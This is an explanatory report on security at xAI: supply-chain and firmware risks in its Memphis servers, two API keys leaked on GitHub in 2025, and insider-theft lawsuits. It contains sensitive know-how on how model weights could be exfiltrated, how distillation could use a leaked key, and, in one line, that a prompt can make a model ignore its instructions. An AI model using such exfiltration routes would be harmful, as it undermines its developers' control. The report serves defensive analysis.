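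On arrival, staff compare seals and serial numbers with the maker's list and open a sample of the machines. If an attacker had altered one percent of the 12,500 servers, or 125, an inspector who opened 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered machine, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If the attacker had altered only one server, the chance would be 2.4 percent. Sampling can therefore detect widespread tampering, but it would usually miss a spy who needs only one machine. Both figures assume that the inspector recognizes the alteration on sight.

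Altered firmware can't be seen from outside, so staff next compute a digital fingerprint of the firmware in each component and compare it with the maker's, or simply overwrite all the firmware with a fresh copy from the maker. A compromised controller can defeat the comparison by reporting the expected fingerprint while it runs something else. Remote attestation, which Supermicro offers on some servers, addresses this problem. A separate security chip measures the firmware as the machine starts and signs the result, and another computer verifies it.

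The controller should join the management network only after that. Technicians replace the factory password, prevent controllers from contacting each other or the internet, and make administrators log in through one closely monitored machine. SC Media quotes similar advice from Chris Jacob of the security company Securonix, who also tells companies to find every controller and establish who owns it. Finding them all can be difficult. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, many servers have one network port that the controller shares with the rest of the machine, and a controller that loses its settings may join whatever network the cable connects to.

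In its tour of Colossus, ServeTheHome described a separate management network, which suggests that xAI or its suppliers followed normal practice in the wiring. It did not report who could log in to that network or from where.

Once a server has its operating system and joins a training run, some of the model's weights pass through it. The fast network lets servers read and write each other's memory directly, so one compromised machine can endanger the others. Copying the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take 40 seconds over one 400-gigabit link, and under five hours even over a one-gigabit management link, a common speed. A careful operator therefore limits how much data can leave the building and investigates large transfers.

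Servers need firmware patches for as long as they run. An operator typically tries new firmware on a few machines, then updates the rest of the site in groups, and keeps an inventory of the version on every controller. If an update failed on one percent of the 12,500 servers, technicians would have to revive 125 machines by hand. Some firmware also requires a restart, which would interrupt a long training run, so managers will be tempted to delay the update until the run ends.

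Repairs bring outsiders and new parts into the halls. ServeTheHome praises the servers as easy to service because a technician can disconnect the cooling and slide out a tray without removing the server from the rack. This would also make it easier for someone to take a part or add one. For the similar H100 server, Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-421GE-TNHR2-LCC* specifies that the liquid cooling requires on-site service, so the manufacturer's employees or partners probably visit Memphis. Operators should escort them, remove the drives before any tray leaves the building, and check replacement parts as thoroughly as new servers. xAI's advertisement for security specialists mentions hall inspections, which could cover such visits.

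When operators retire a server, they have to erase or destroy its drives. Overwriting works less reliably on flash than on spinning disks, because a flash drive moves data around internally and may keep old copies. Operators usually either encrypt the drives from the start and destroy the key at the end, or shred the drives. They also need to clear the controller and the network cards, which can hold passwords and network settings. Some of this work is also needed when a new tenant takes over machines that stay in the rack.

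### Firmware flaws found in 2025 and 2026

A digital signature is supposed to prevent anyone except the manufacturer from writing firmware for a controller. The manufacturer signs each release with a secret key, and the controller refuses a file whose signature does not match. In January 2025 it became public that an attacker could get some Supermicro controllers to accept altered firmware anyway. Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of fixes to solve the problem, according to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), written for the firmware security company Binarly. Binarly defeated the first two fixes, then tested the third, from January 2026, and found that it worked.

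Other researchers looked at different parts of the controllers. In June 2026 Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credited the cloud provider CoreWeave, whose "red team" attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, with finding a flaw. GCVE's public register lists it as *CVE-2026-3820* (2026). Network World reported that HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 flaws in controllers from eight vendors in August. In September *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's website, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, firmware that several manufacturers share and that Supermicro uses in its newest servers.

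| Made public | Flaw | Found by | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Login bypass in AMI MegaRAC, firmware used by several server makers (CVE-2024-54085) | Eclypsium | 10 out of 10, critical | New firmware in March 2025 |
| September 2025 | Supermicro controllers accept altered firmware (CVE-2025-7937, CVE-2025-6198) | Binarly | High | New firmware, which Binarly defeated |
| January 2026 | The same check fails again (CVE-2025-12006, CVE-2025-12007) | Binarly | 7.2, high | New firmware, which passed Binarly's tests |
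| June 2026 | A Supermicro controller can run unintended commands (CVE-2026-3820) | CoreWeave | 7.2, high | New firmware |
| August and September 2026 | Flaws in controllers from eight vendors, including Supermicro, Dell and OpenBMC | runZero | Critical for some in OpenBMC | Mostly unpatched in August |

The AMI flaw is the only one in the table that attackers are known to have used, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in June 2025. Supermicro said it knew of no malicious use of its own flaws. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reported the same for the September 2025 pair.

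The 7.2 ratings are below critical because an attacker first needs administrator rights on the controller. An attacker with those rights can already do a lot of damage, but altered firmware would let them keep access after the owner changes the password. These flaws are therefore most useful to an insider, or to an outsider who has already obtained a password.

In May 2026, the security company Lava found 36,872 server management controllers reachable from the public internet, most of them in Supermicro servers. About two-thirds gave out data that helps attackers guess passwords, because of a weakness in a 2004 standard that no patch can remove. Help Net Security reports that two of the controllers still had factory passwords. They belonged to an American company that rents out servers, which fixed the problem after Lava reported it. Totals vary with the method, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers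 making up some of the world's most important servers* gives 86,000 exposed controllers, based on runZero's scans.

Such a scan would not find a controller on an isolated network, and Colossus seems to have such a network. But isolation alone is not enough. Moore's data from the internal networks of runZero's customers suggests that an intruder who reached the internal network could take over roughly one controller in three without cracking a password. Before his discoveries, the share was about 12 percent. Those customers may not resemble an AI developer, but it would be optimistic to assume that xAI's controllers were immune.

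It is unknown whether any of the Supermicro flaws affected Colossus. Supermicro's current specification for the Intel version of its liquid-cooled H100 server names a motherboard called X13DEG-M. The January 2026 list of affected products in Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a closely related board, the X13DEG-QT, but not the X13DEG-M. The omission is mildly reassuring, but ServeTheHome did not give a model number for the servers in Memphis, so their use of the X13DEG-M is an inference. A version with AMD processors would have a different board, and the site's storage and ordinary computing servers are different models. The Blackwell machines at Colossus 2 are newer and therefore more likely to run OpenBMC.

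Supermicro also warns that some boards need a transitional firmware version before the corrected one. If every server in the first build did, the fix would take 25,000 installations instead of 12,500. Ivanov adds that Supermicro still signs firmware for the boards he tested with the same key, and that Binarly's altered firmware had run on one of them whether or not the root of trust was on. The January fix blocks that method, but a buyer in 2024 who relied on the protections in Supermicro's catalog would have had less security than advertised.

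### The implant report and the smuggling case

People also sometimes cite two controversies about Supermicro against its customers. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro motherboards during production, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had examined its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and expanded on it in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

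The claim is therefore weak evidence even about the servers it described, which were years older than Colossus. The possibility it raised is still real, because a server maker depends on many suppliers and a buyer cannot inspect every component. The firmware flaws are better documented, and an attacker could exploit them without bribing anyone in a factory.

The smuggling case is much better supported. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and the broker Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to violate export controls by sending AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. A logistics firm repacked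 them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. When auditors came to count the servers, the conspirators allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas, and Sun used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Its independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate, according to Fortune (2026).

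None of this is evidence that anyone tampered with servers bound for Memphis. The defendants allegedly delivered machines to the wrong country, and the buyers wanted them in working order. The Department of Justice does not allege that the defendants altered servers for American customers. The replicas would also have been useless against xAI, because anyone who connected one would have found that it did not run.

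The case bears on how far a buyer should rely on Supermicro's own checks. If the charges are true, a board member deceived the company's compliance staff for more than a year with false records. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, adds that Nasdaq temporarily delisted the company in 2018 because it had not filed financial reports, and that its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024 over similar concerns. The people who handle accounting and export control are not the ones who write firmware, but these failures are still a reason for xAI to do its own checks of serial numbers and firmware instead of accepting the manufacturer's paperwork.

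### Buying directly instead of renting

xAI dealt directly with Supermicro and Dell, which limited the number of companies between the factory and its data halls. It can choose the firmware, turn off functions it does not need and decide when to patch. Customers who rent computers from a cloud provider usually cannot access the management controllers and must trust the provider to protect them.

The largest cloud providers design much of their own hardware. Google puts a security chip called Titan in its servers to check their firmware, and Amazon has moved many management functions to its own Nitro hardware. These providers can leave out features that an attacker might exploit, and they depend less on a server manufacturer for patches. xAI gave up these advantages by buying commercial servers. When somebody finds a flaw in a Supermicro or Dell controller, xAI probably has to wait for the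 fix like other customers.

CoreWeave's discovery suggests that a company can buy Supermicro equipment and still have people who test it thoroughly. Every Supermicro customer that installs the resulting fix benefits from such work. A similar team would cost a trivial amount compared with the two Memphis sites. Finding the specialists and giving them the authority to take servers out of a training run would be harder than paying for them.

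A flaw in Supermicro's firmware may not affect Dell's servers, so using two suppliers makes it less likely that one mistake will expose the whole site. It also means xAI has to follow both companies' security notices and test two sets of updates, in addition to handling the differences between chip generations.

xAI built the first phase so quickly that it probably could not check its machines in 2024 as carefully as a good cloud provider would. It could have caught up on much of that work since, because firmware, passwords and network rules can all be changed after a server is installed.

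## The API keys for private models leaked on GitHub in 2025

The best-documented security failures at xAI involved software rather than the computer halls in Memphis. Twice in 2025, someone with access to the company's internal models published an API key on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Anyone who copied one of the keys could send questions to dozens of models, some of which xAI had never released. Both leaks were apparently accidental.

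### An xAI employee's key, March to May

On March 2, 2025, GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for passwords and keys, found an xAI API key in a public GitHub repository. The key was in a file called .env, where programmers commonly keep settings and passwords. GitGuardian's system automatically emailed the person who had uploaded it, a free service the company offers all developers. The address ended in x.ai, xAI's own domain, but the system was sending hundreds of similar emails at the time and nobody at GitGuardian looked further.

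Almost two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found the key independently. He announced the leak on LinkedIn and tagged GitGuardian. The uploader was a member of xAI's technical staff, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the website of journalist Brian Krebs. On April 30, 59 days after the automated email, the key still worked.

GitGuardian then had trouble finding someone at xAI to notify. Many companies list a security contact in a standard file on their website, named security.txt. xAI's site had no such file, and the one at X had expired in January 2024. After a few hours, GitGuardian settled on safety@x.ai and emailed it at 11 a.m. Eastern time on April 30. The reply, 12 hours later, asked GitGuardian to submit the report through HackerOne, a platform where companies run "bug bounty" programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. GitGuardian did not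 want a reward and considered the referral bad practice, because a report can wait hours or days on such a platform before the right people see it. A few hours after the reply, the repository disappeared from GitHub and the key stopped working, but nobody at xAI told GitGuardian.

Taking down a repository stops new people from finding a key on GitHub, but anyone who has already copied the key can use it until it is revoked, after which xAI's servers reject it. KrebsOnSecurity reported only that the repository was gone. The evidence that the key was revoked comes from GitGuardian, which did not explain how it knew. Its claim is credible, though, because the company can test whether an xAI key is valid, according to its reference page *X AI API Key*.

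The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's internal documents. GitGuardian named a few models the account could use, including grok-2-1212, which was already public, grok-2.5V, which appeared to be unreleased, and research-grok-2p5v-1018, which looked like a development version. GitGuardian described tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04 as private.

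Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI seemed to have fine-tuned some of the models on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data. This is plausible, but he may have inferred it largely from the models' names. GitGuardian stopped investigating once it had seen what the account could access, and wrote that it could only speculate about the training data. If Fourrier was right, the leak endangered other companies' information as well as xAI's, because Tesla was a separate company and SpaceX did not yet own xAI in 2025.

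### Marko Elez's key, July

On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez uploaded a script called agent.py to GitHub that contained an xAI API key. Elez was a 25-year-old employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which Musk had led until that spring. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that the key worked for at least 52 models. The newest was grok-4-0709, which xAI had created on July 9.

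*A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk*, in Tom's Guide, describes all 52 models as private. That is probably wrong, because xAI released Grok 4 to the public the same week. KrebsOnSecurity described them as models that xAI uses and did not say how many were private.

GitGuardian again found the key first. Caturegli emailed Elez, and the repository disappeared shortly afterwards, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article on July 14. CPO Magazine wrote in one sentence that the key "was reportedly removed" and that it still worked, which shows how easily people confuse removing a key with revoking it. The date xAI revoked the key is not publicly known. Published evidence shows that the exposure lasted at least into a second day but does not support a longer estimate.

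It is also unclear why Elez had the key. He had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining the government, but KrebsOnSecurity does not name xAI as one of them or say whose account the key belonged to. If he had kept the key from an earlier job, xAI should have cancelled it when he left. He may instead have received it for government work. Reuters reported in April that DOGE was using Grok heavily, but could not establish how. Each explanation implies a different mistake, and only xAI or Elez could confirm which is right.

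Much of the alarm about this leak came from Elez's access to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration, the Treasury and other agencies. The xAI key is not known to have given access to any of them. Caturegli was concerned that a person who mishandles one secret may mishandle others.

KrebsOnSecurity's July article says the earlier leak also came from a DOGE employee. The site's May article and GitGuardian's account mention only an xAI employee. The same person could have been both, but the July article gives no evidence that the leaker worked for DOGE.

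### How a key gets into public code

Developers can limit the damage from a later leak when they create a key in the console, the web page for managing an xAI account. According to GitGuardian's undated reference page, an xAI key can be restricted to certain models and types of request, but not to certain internet addresses, so a stolen key works from anywhere. A thief can use only the models the key allows, and only until the key expires. If the employee's key had been set to expire after a week, it would have stopped working by March 9, 52 days before GitGuardian wrote to xAI.

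The developer's program must then send the key with every request. The easiest method is to paste the key into the program, as Elez seems to have done in agent.py. Keeping it in a separate settings file is safer, and a secret manager, which stores passwords and hands them to programs as they run, is safer still. SpaceXSI's *Security* recommends both alternatives to xAI's customers, along with replacing keys regularly. But a settings file only helps if it stays off GitHub, so developers normally put its name on a list of files for the upload software to skip. The xAI employee had a separate settings file but uploaded it with everything else.

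The upload is the last chance to stop the leak completely. A scanner on the developer's computer can check files for keys before they are uploaded. GitHub's push protection blocks uploads that appear to contain a known type of key. xAI's keys begin with "xai-", which makes them fairly easy to recognize, but push protection only covers formats that GitHub has added, and a developer can override the block.

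Once a key is public, revoking it quickly matters most, because criminals can scan GitHub as easily as GitGuardian does. Deleting the key from the file does not help much, because the old version stays in the repository's history and other people may have copied the repository. According to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*, GitHub also scans public repositories after the upload and can alert the repository's owner or the company that issued the key. An alert to the issuer is more useful because the issuer can revoke the key immediately, without waiting for the person who leaked it to read an email.

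If nobody sees these alerts, the issuer may still notice that a key is suddenly being used from an unfamiliar place or for far more requests than usual. Otherwise, the issuer has to rely on an outsider to find the key and report it, which works only if the outsider can find a contact address and somebody reads the messages sent there.

Such mistakes are common. GitGuardian finds about ten xAI keys in every million commits (sets of changes that developers record in a repository). In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for the cybersecurity agency CISA had exposed passwords to many of the agency's internal systems in a public repository.

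The security company Truffle Security searched a copy of 224 million public repositories for keys and passwords, and in July 2026 tested the ones it found. Its report, *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), says that 543,699 still worked and that half of these had been public for more than 784 days. That median shows how long neglected keys can survive, but it doesn't show that 59 days was quick for the xAI employee's key, because it leaves out every leak that was fixed promptly.

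### Which controls failed

The table compares the two leaks at each step.

| Control | Employee's key, March to May 2025 | Elez's key, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the key out of public code | Failed | Failed |
| Blocking the upload | GitHub apparently did not recognize xAI keys yet | GitHub probably did not block xAI keys yet |
| Alert to the uploader | Email on March 2, no visible result | Repository gone soon after an email |
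| Narrow permissions | At least 60 models | At least 52 models |
| Short lifetime | Still valid after 59 days | Still valid the next day, too early to judge |
| Usage alerts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Channel for outside reports | Reply after 12 hours, with a referral to HackerOne | No known report to xAI |
| Revocation | A few hours after the reply | Date unknown |

xAI's clearest failure was not limiting each key's access. Few jobs can require a single key for a SpaceX model, a filter for posts on X and dozens of other models, though a researcher who compares models may need access to many of them. Two keys that leaked four months apart each worked for more than 50 models, so broad access may have been the default for xAI's internal accounts. Two cases are too few, however, to rule out that both people happened to have unusually wide access.

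xAI also failed to find the employee's key itself. An outside company with no inside knowledge spotted it through routine scanning, and xAI could have run or bought the same kind of scan for its own keys and staff addresses. GitGuardian sells this service, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the danger of leaks. However, Caturegli discovered the key on his own, so the basic facts do not depend on GitGuardian alone.

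GitHub added protection for xAI keys in stages, mostly too late for these two leaks. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support (May 2025)* (2025), dated May 19, lists xAI keys among the types that GitHub had begun detecting over the previous month. From July 22, GitHub could also check whether a leaked xAI key still worked, according to its *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025). GitHub announced push protection, which blocks uploads containing detected keys, in *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) on August 5, 23 days after Elez's upload. The notice does not say which day blocking began, so there is a small chance that it was already active in July and that Elez overrode it.

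Anthropic had better protection before either leak. GitHub (2024) announced that from August 2024 it would forward any Anthropic key it found in a public repository to Anthropic, which would revoke the key and notify the user. xAI had opened its API to outside developers only in late 2024, so it had less time to set this up. It has since joined the same program. According to its customer documentation as of October 2026, xAI disables any leaked key that GitHub finds and emails the owner. It is unknown when this began. If it had been in place in March 2025 and had covered internal accounts, the employee's key would probably have been useless within hours.

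Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that the two-month exposure pointed to "insufficient internal monitoring". That is fair criticism of how xAI looked for leaked keys, but it is harder to judge whether xAI's usage alerts failed. Those alerts respond to unusual activity, so they had nothing to detect if nobody abused the key.

The reporting channel worked badly, but xAI fixed the problem within about a day of GitGuardian's email, without waiting for a submission to HackerOne. By February 2026 xAI had published a security.txt file with a dedicated address, vulnerabilities@x.ai, in addition to the HackerOne program. The file reserves safety@x.ai, the address GitGuardian had used, for problems with the models' behavior. GitGuardian's email may therefore have reached the wrong team first, which would explain part of the 12-hour delay. The file was set to expire on June 7, 2026, and it is unknown whether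 xAI renewed it.

### Querying a model and copying its weights

When a request arrives, xAI's servers check the key, confirm that the account may use the requested model and pass the request to machines that hold the model's weights in memory. These machines calculate an answer and send it back as text. The weights stay on those machines, and the key only determines whether the servers will do the calculation.

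Anyone with a leaked key could ask the models anything that the account's owner could. The private models were the most sensitive part of the leak because a model fine-tuned on internal documents can sometimes repeat passages from them. Repeated questions might have extracted some of SpaceX's or Tesla's information. The name tweet-rejector suggests that the model filtered posts on X. If it did, a spammer could have tested messages against it until some got through. Caturegli saw no indication that the employee's key gave access to federal or user data.

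Someone with a leaked key could also have collected a model's answers to train an imitation of it, a practice called distillation that SpaceX warns investors about. A leaked internal key, unlike an ordinary customer's, would have allowed this with unreleased models too.

Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, went further and told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could alter the model or try to plant code in the supply chain. The published facts do not support this. A prompt can make a model ignore its instructions, but it affects only that conversation and does not change the weights. To alter the model for other users, an attacker would need permission to train or replace it, and no published account mentions either key having that permission.

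There is no public evidence that either key allowed anyone to download weights. Copying all of a model's weights requires access to the disks or memory that hold them, which are normally protected by different passwords and networks. Queries generally don't reveal weights, although researchers showed in 2024 that carefully chosen queries could recover one layer of some OpenAI models. One layer is not enough to run a model, and OpenAI has since restricted the feature the researchers used.

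The leaked keys are not known to have given access to Colossus, and requests made with them may not have gone to Memphis. According to its current documentation, xAI does not guarantee where it processes requests sent to the standard API address.

A hypothetical example shows how different the two kinds of theft are. Suppose someone found the employee's key on March 2 and used it continuously until April 30, receiving 100 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. Over those 59 days, or about 5.1 million seconds, they would receive about 510 million tokens, which is roughly 2 gigabytes of text.

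An intruder who reached the disk storing the weights of a model the size of Grok-1 could copy them in 251 seconds, a little over four minutes, over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, which take up 314 gigabytes at 8 bits each.

The thief with the key would have about a million answers of 500 tokens each. That is plenty for fine-tuning, but the thief would still need a model to start from, and that model would learn only what the questions happened to bring out. An intruder who copied the original model would have all its abilities. xAI could immediately stop the thief with the key by revoking it, but could do nothing to undo the theft of the model itself.

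The type of data matters more than the amount. A program can hold many conversations at once, and 100 of them at the same speed would produce about 200 gigabytes of text in 59 days. That is not far from the size of the weights, but it would still be only a collection of answers. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the single conversation would cost about $5,100, which could go unnoticed in an AI researcher's account. A hundred conversations would cost about $510,000, which should trigger a usage alert.

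Part of the harm has faded. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2, the family that includes grok-2-1212. Musk called the published model Grok 2.5, so it may be related to the exposed grok-2.5V and its research version, but a similar name is not proof. By October 2026 xAI had moved on to Grok 4.7, so there is little reason to imitate a model from 2024. Any information about rockets or cars in the fine-tuned models could stay sensitive for longer. Publishing a general model does not reveal what its private versions learned, and xAI is not known to have released any of those versions.

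### Signs of misuse and later leaks

None of the accounts of the two leaks reports that anyone misused a key. *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in the cloud security company Wiz's incident catalog, classifies the leak of the employee's key as research that ended in responsible disclosure. The researchers themselves used the keys to test them and see which models they worked for.

This is weak evidence that nobody else did. Only xAI's logs would show whether anyone did, and the company has not published any findings. According to its current documentation, xAI stores customers' requests and answers for 30 days and then deletes them automatically. If the same rule applied to the employee's account in 2025, the contents of everything sent before March 31, about half of the period, had been deleted by April 30. xAI may have kept other records for longer, such as the number of requests per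 day.

At Together AI, which runs models for other businesses, an outsider with worse intentions was the first to find a leaked credential. An AI coding agent had uploaded it to a public repository. The outsider used it to download samples of stored customer prompts from June and July 2026 and then tried out the secrets in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, a secondary source. That credential gave access to stored data, whereas the two xAI keys are only known to have given access to models.

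No third leak of a key to xAI's private models has become public. As of August 2026, KrebsOnSecurity listed only the two from 2025 among its articles on xAI. Later reports describe a different problem, the exposure of customers' code and data through xAI's coding tool, Grok Build (The Hacker News, 2026, *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage*; Fadilpašić, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*). More keys may still have leaked. xAI now disables the keys GitHub finds, so a key published by an employee could stop working before any outside researcher noticed it.

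## Employees, internal controls and exposed user data

The people who leaked the two API keys in 2025 apparently did so by accident. Other cases that year involved deliberate or allegedly deliberate acts, and they bear on how well xAI controls people who already have access. xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying its confidential files, and it twice reported that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without approval.

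### Why insiders matter more at a lab-run site

A developer that rents from a cloud provider shares control of its models with that provider. The provider's technicians can enter the data halls and reach the management controllers, but they do not normally have accounts on the developer's systems. The engineers who can open the model files work for the developer and have no badge for the building. If an engineer misuses an account, the provider may have records of it that the engineer cannot delete.

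At Colossus, xAI owns the Grok models, runs the building and decides who gets an administrator's account. One employee could therefore hold a badge for the halls, administrator rights on the servers and permission to edit the logs without approval from anyone outside the company. It is unknown whether anyone there has ever had all three. xAI can separate these powers internally, for example by putting a team with no access to the models in charge of the logs. But a manager who is behind schedule can waive an internal rule more easily than one that another company enforces.

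Companies usually rely on four controls against insiders. The first, least privilege, means giving each person only the access their job requires. Suppose 100 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing that access in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. With ten people, it falls to about 1 percent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but whatever the figure is, the risk shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of people.

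Two-person approval reduces the risk further by requiring a second employee's consent for actions such as exporting weights. Ten people form 45 pairs, so under the same assumption the chance that two of the ten are dishonest in the same year is below 0.005 percent. The real benefit is smaller because colleagues trust each other and often approve requests they have barely read.

Logs of who opened, copied or changed something help only if that person can't alter or delete them and somebody reads them soon enough to act. As a last control, when employees leave, the company closes their accounts, deactivates their badges, takes back their laptops and checks what they copied in the preceding weeks. This check works best on the day somebody resigns, while the company still has some leverage over them.

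### The lawsuit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and worked on developing and training Grok. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which the company filed in federal court in California, it accuses him of stealing trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement. The sequence of events, according to xAI, was as follows:

| Date in 2025 | xAI's account |
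|---|---|
| July 25 | Li copies files from his work laptop to storage he controls. The same day he receives the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares |
| July 28 | Li resigns, having accepted a job at OpenAI |
| August 1 | On his last day, Li certifies that he has returned all company material |
| August 11 | xAI finds the copying in its logs and sends Li a demand letter. Li changes the password of the account that holds the files |
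| August 14 and 15 | With his lawyer present, Li admits taking the files and trying to hide it |
| August 18 | Li agrees to a search of his devices and accounts, but leaves out the password for the main account |
| August 28 | xAI sues |

The complaint vaguely describes what Li took as "cutting-edge AI technologies" related to Grok. In its later suit against OpenAI, xAI claimed that Li had uploaded xAI's entire source code, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but accounts of the alleged theft describe source code.

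xAI says it discovered the copying during a routine review of logs from software "designed to detect and prevent data exfiltration", meaning the unauthorized removal of data. Li had allegedly deleted his browser history and system logs and had renamed and compressed the files. The software's records survived this, which is a point in xAI's favor. However, the software didn't prevent the upload, and xAI noticed it only after 17 days, when Li had been gone for ten.

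If xAI had reviewed the logs when Li resigned, it could have found the copying three days after it happened, while he still worked there. Instead, it relied on the certificate he signed on his last day. xAI says in its complaint that his false promises led it to let him leave "without any further investigation". The statement, which xAI made to show that Li had deceived it, also suggests that the company did not routinely check what departing engineers had copied, even one with access to its core technology.

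It is harder to judge how widely xAI restricted access to its code. The company describes Li's access as "restricted and controlled" but also says he had access to components across its entire technology stack, which an early engineer may have needed. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI claimed in the OpenAI suit that it limited Grok's code and data center specifications to a small group, restricted transfers to outside systems and monitored unusual downloads. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so xAI had a legal reason to describe its controls favorably.

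The company also says it checks the backgrounds of employees who may access its data. A background check would probably not have flagged Li, a recent Stanford PhD with a record of published research.

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on September 2, 2025, signing the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) with changes. The order required Li to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. It also barred him from doing any generative AI work for OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion.

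The judge found that xAI's evidence met the requirements for a temporary order. This was a preliminary assessment, not a finding that Li stole anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the court would issue an order, but objected to parts of it under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

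That objection mattered because the FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to his court filings. Agents took phones, computers and a flash drive. On September 9 the judge ruled that he must appear for questioning but could refuse individual questions on Fifth Amendment grounds. She scheduled a hearing for December 2 on whether to replace the temporary order with a longer one. It is unclear from published accounts how that hearing ended or whether prosecutors have charged him. xAI's claims, including that Li confessed, therefore remain allegations.

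The case is only indirectly connected to Memphis. Li lived in California, and xAI accuses him of copying files from a laptop, not from the servers at Colossus. Engineers commonly keep source code on laptops, while the weights of a large model normally stay on storage servers with separate access rules. The case suggests that in July 2025 a trusted employee could move valuable files out of the company without anyone stopping him. The lawsuit does not describe the controls on model weights in Memphis, so it is unclear whether an employee could have taken those too.

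### Other departures and the suit against OpenAI

On September 24, 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that its rival had hired at least eight of its employees to get its secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported. xAI amended its complaint twice, and many of its allegations concern the last weeks of somebody's employment or the time just after it, so they bear on how xAI handled departures:

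| What xAI alleged about former employees | Control that the allegation tests |
|---|---|
| An engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code by AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby Apple devices | Blocking transfers that bypass the company network |
| A senior finance executive took a confidential plan for expanding the data centers to OpenAI | Limiting sensitive documents to those who need them |
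| Two people kept work chats on their devices | Removing company data from personal devices |
| One person refused to certify what had happened to confidential information | Making checks that do not depend on a signature |
| One person tried to reach hiring data and data center optimization data after leaving | Closing accounts on the last day |

The row about chats and the last two rows come from Dataconomy. Its summary does not mention whether the last attempt succeeded. If it failed, xAI's controls worked in that case. Courthouse News adds that one engineer allegedly copied a recording of a meeting where Musk spoke.

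OpenAI denied wrongdoing, writing in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that Li had never worked there and that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code before starting his new job. He deleted it during garden leave, when a departing employee is still on the payroll but no longer working. xAI also alleged that Li opened his accounts from OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with his never having joined. OpenAI had offered him a job and then withdrawn the offer.

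Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the new version for good on June 15, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

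Her rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether the employees took the files or whether xAI's safeguards were good enough. The restraining order against Li also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. As Beck Reed Riden points out, the order kept him from starting work there, so xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

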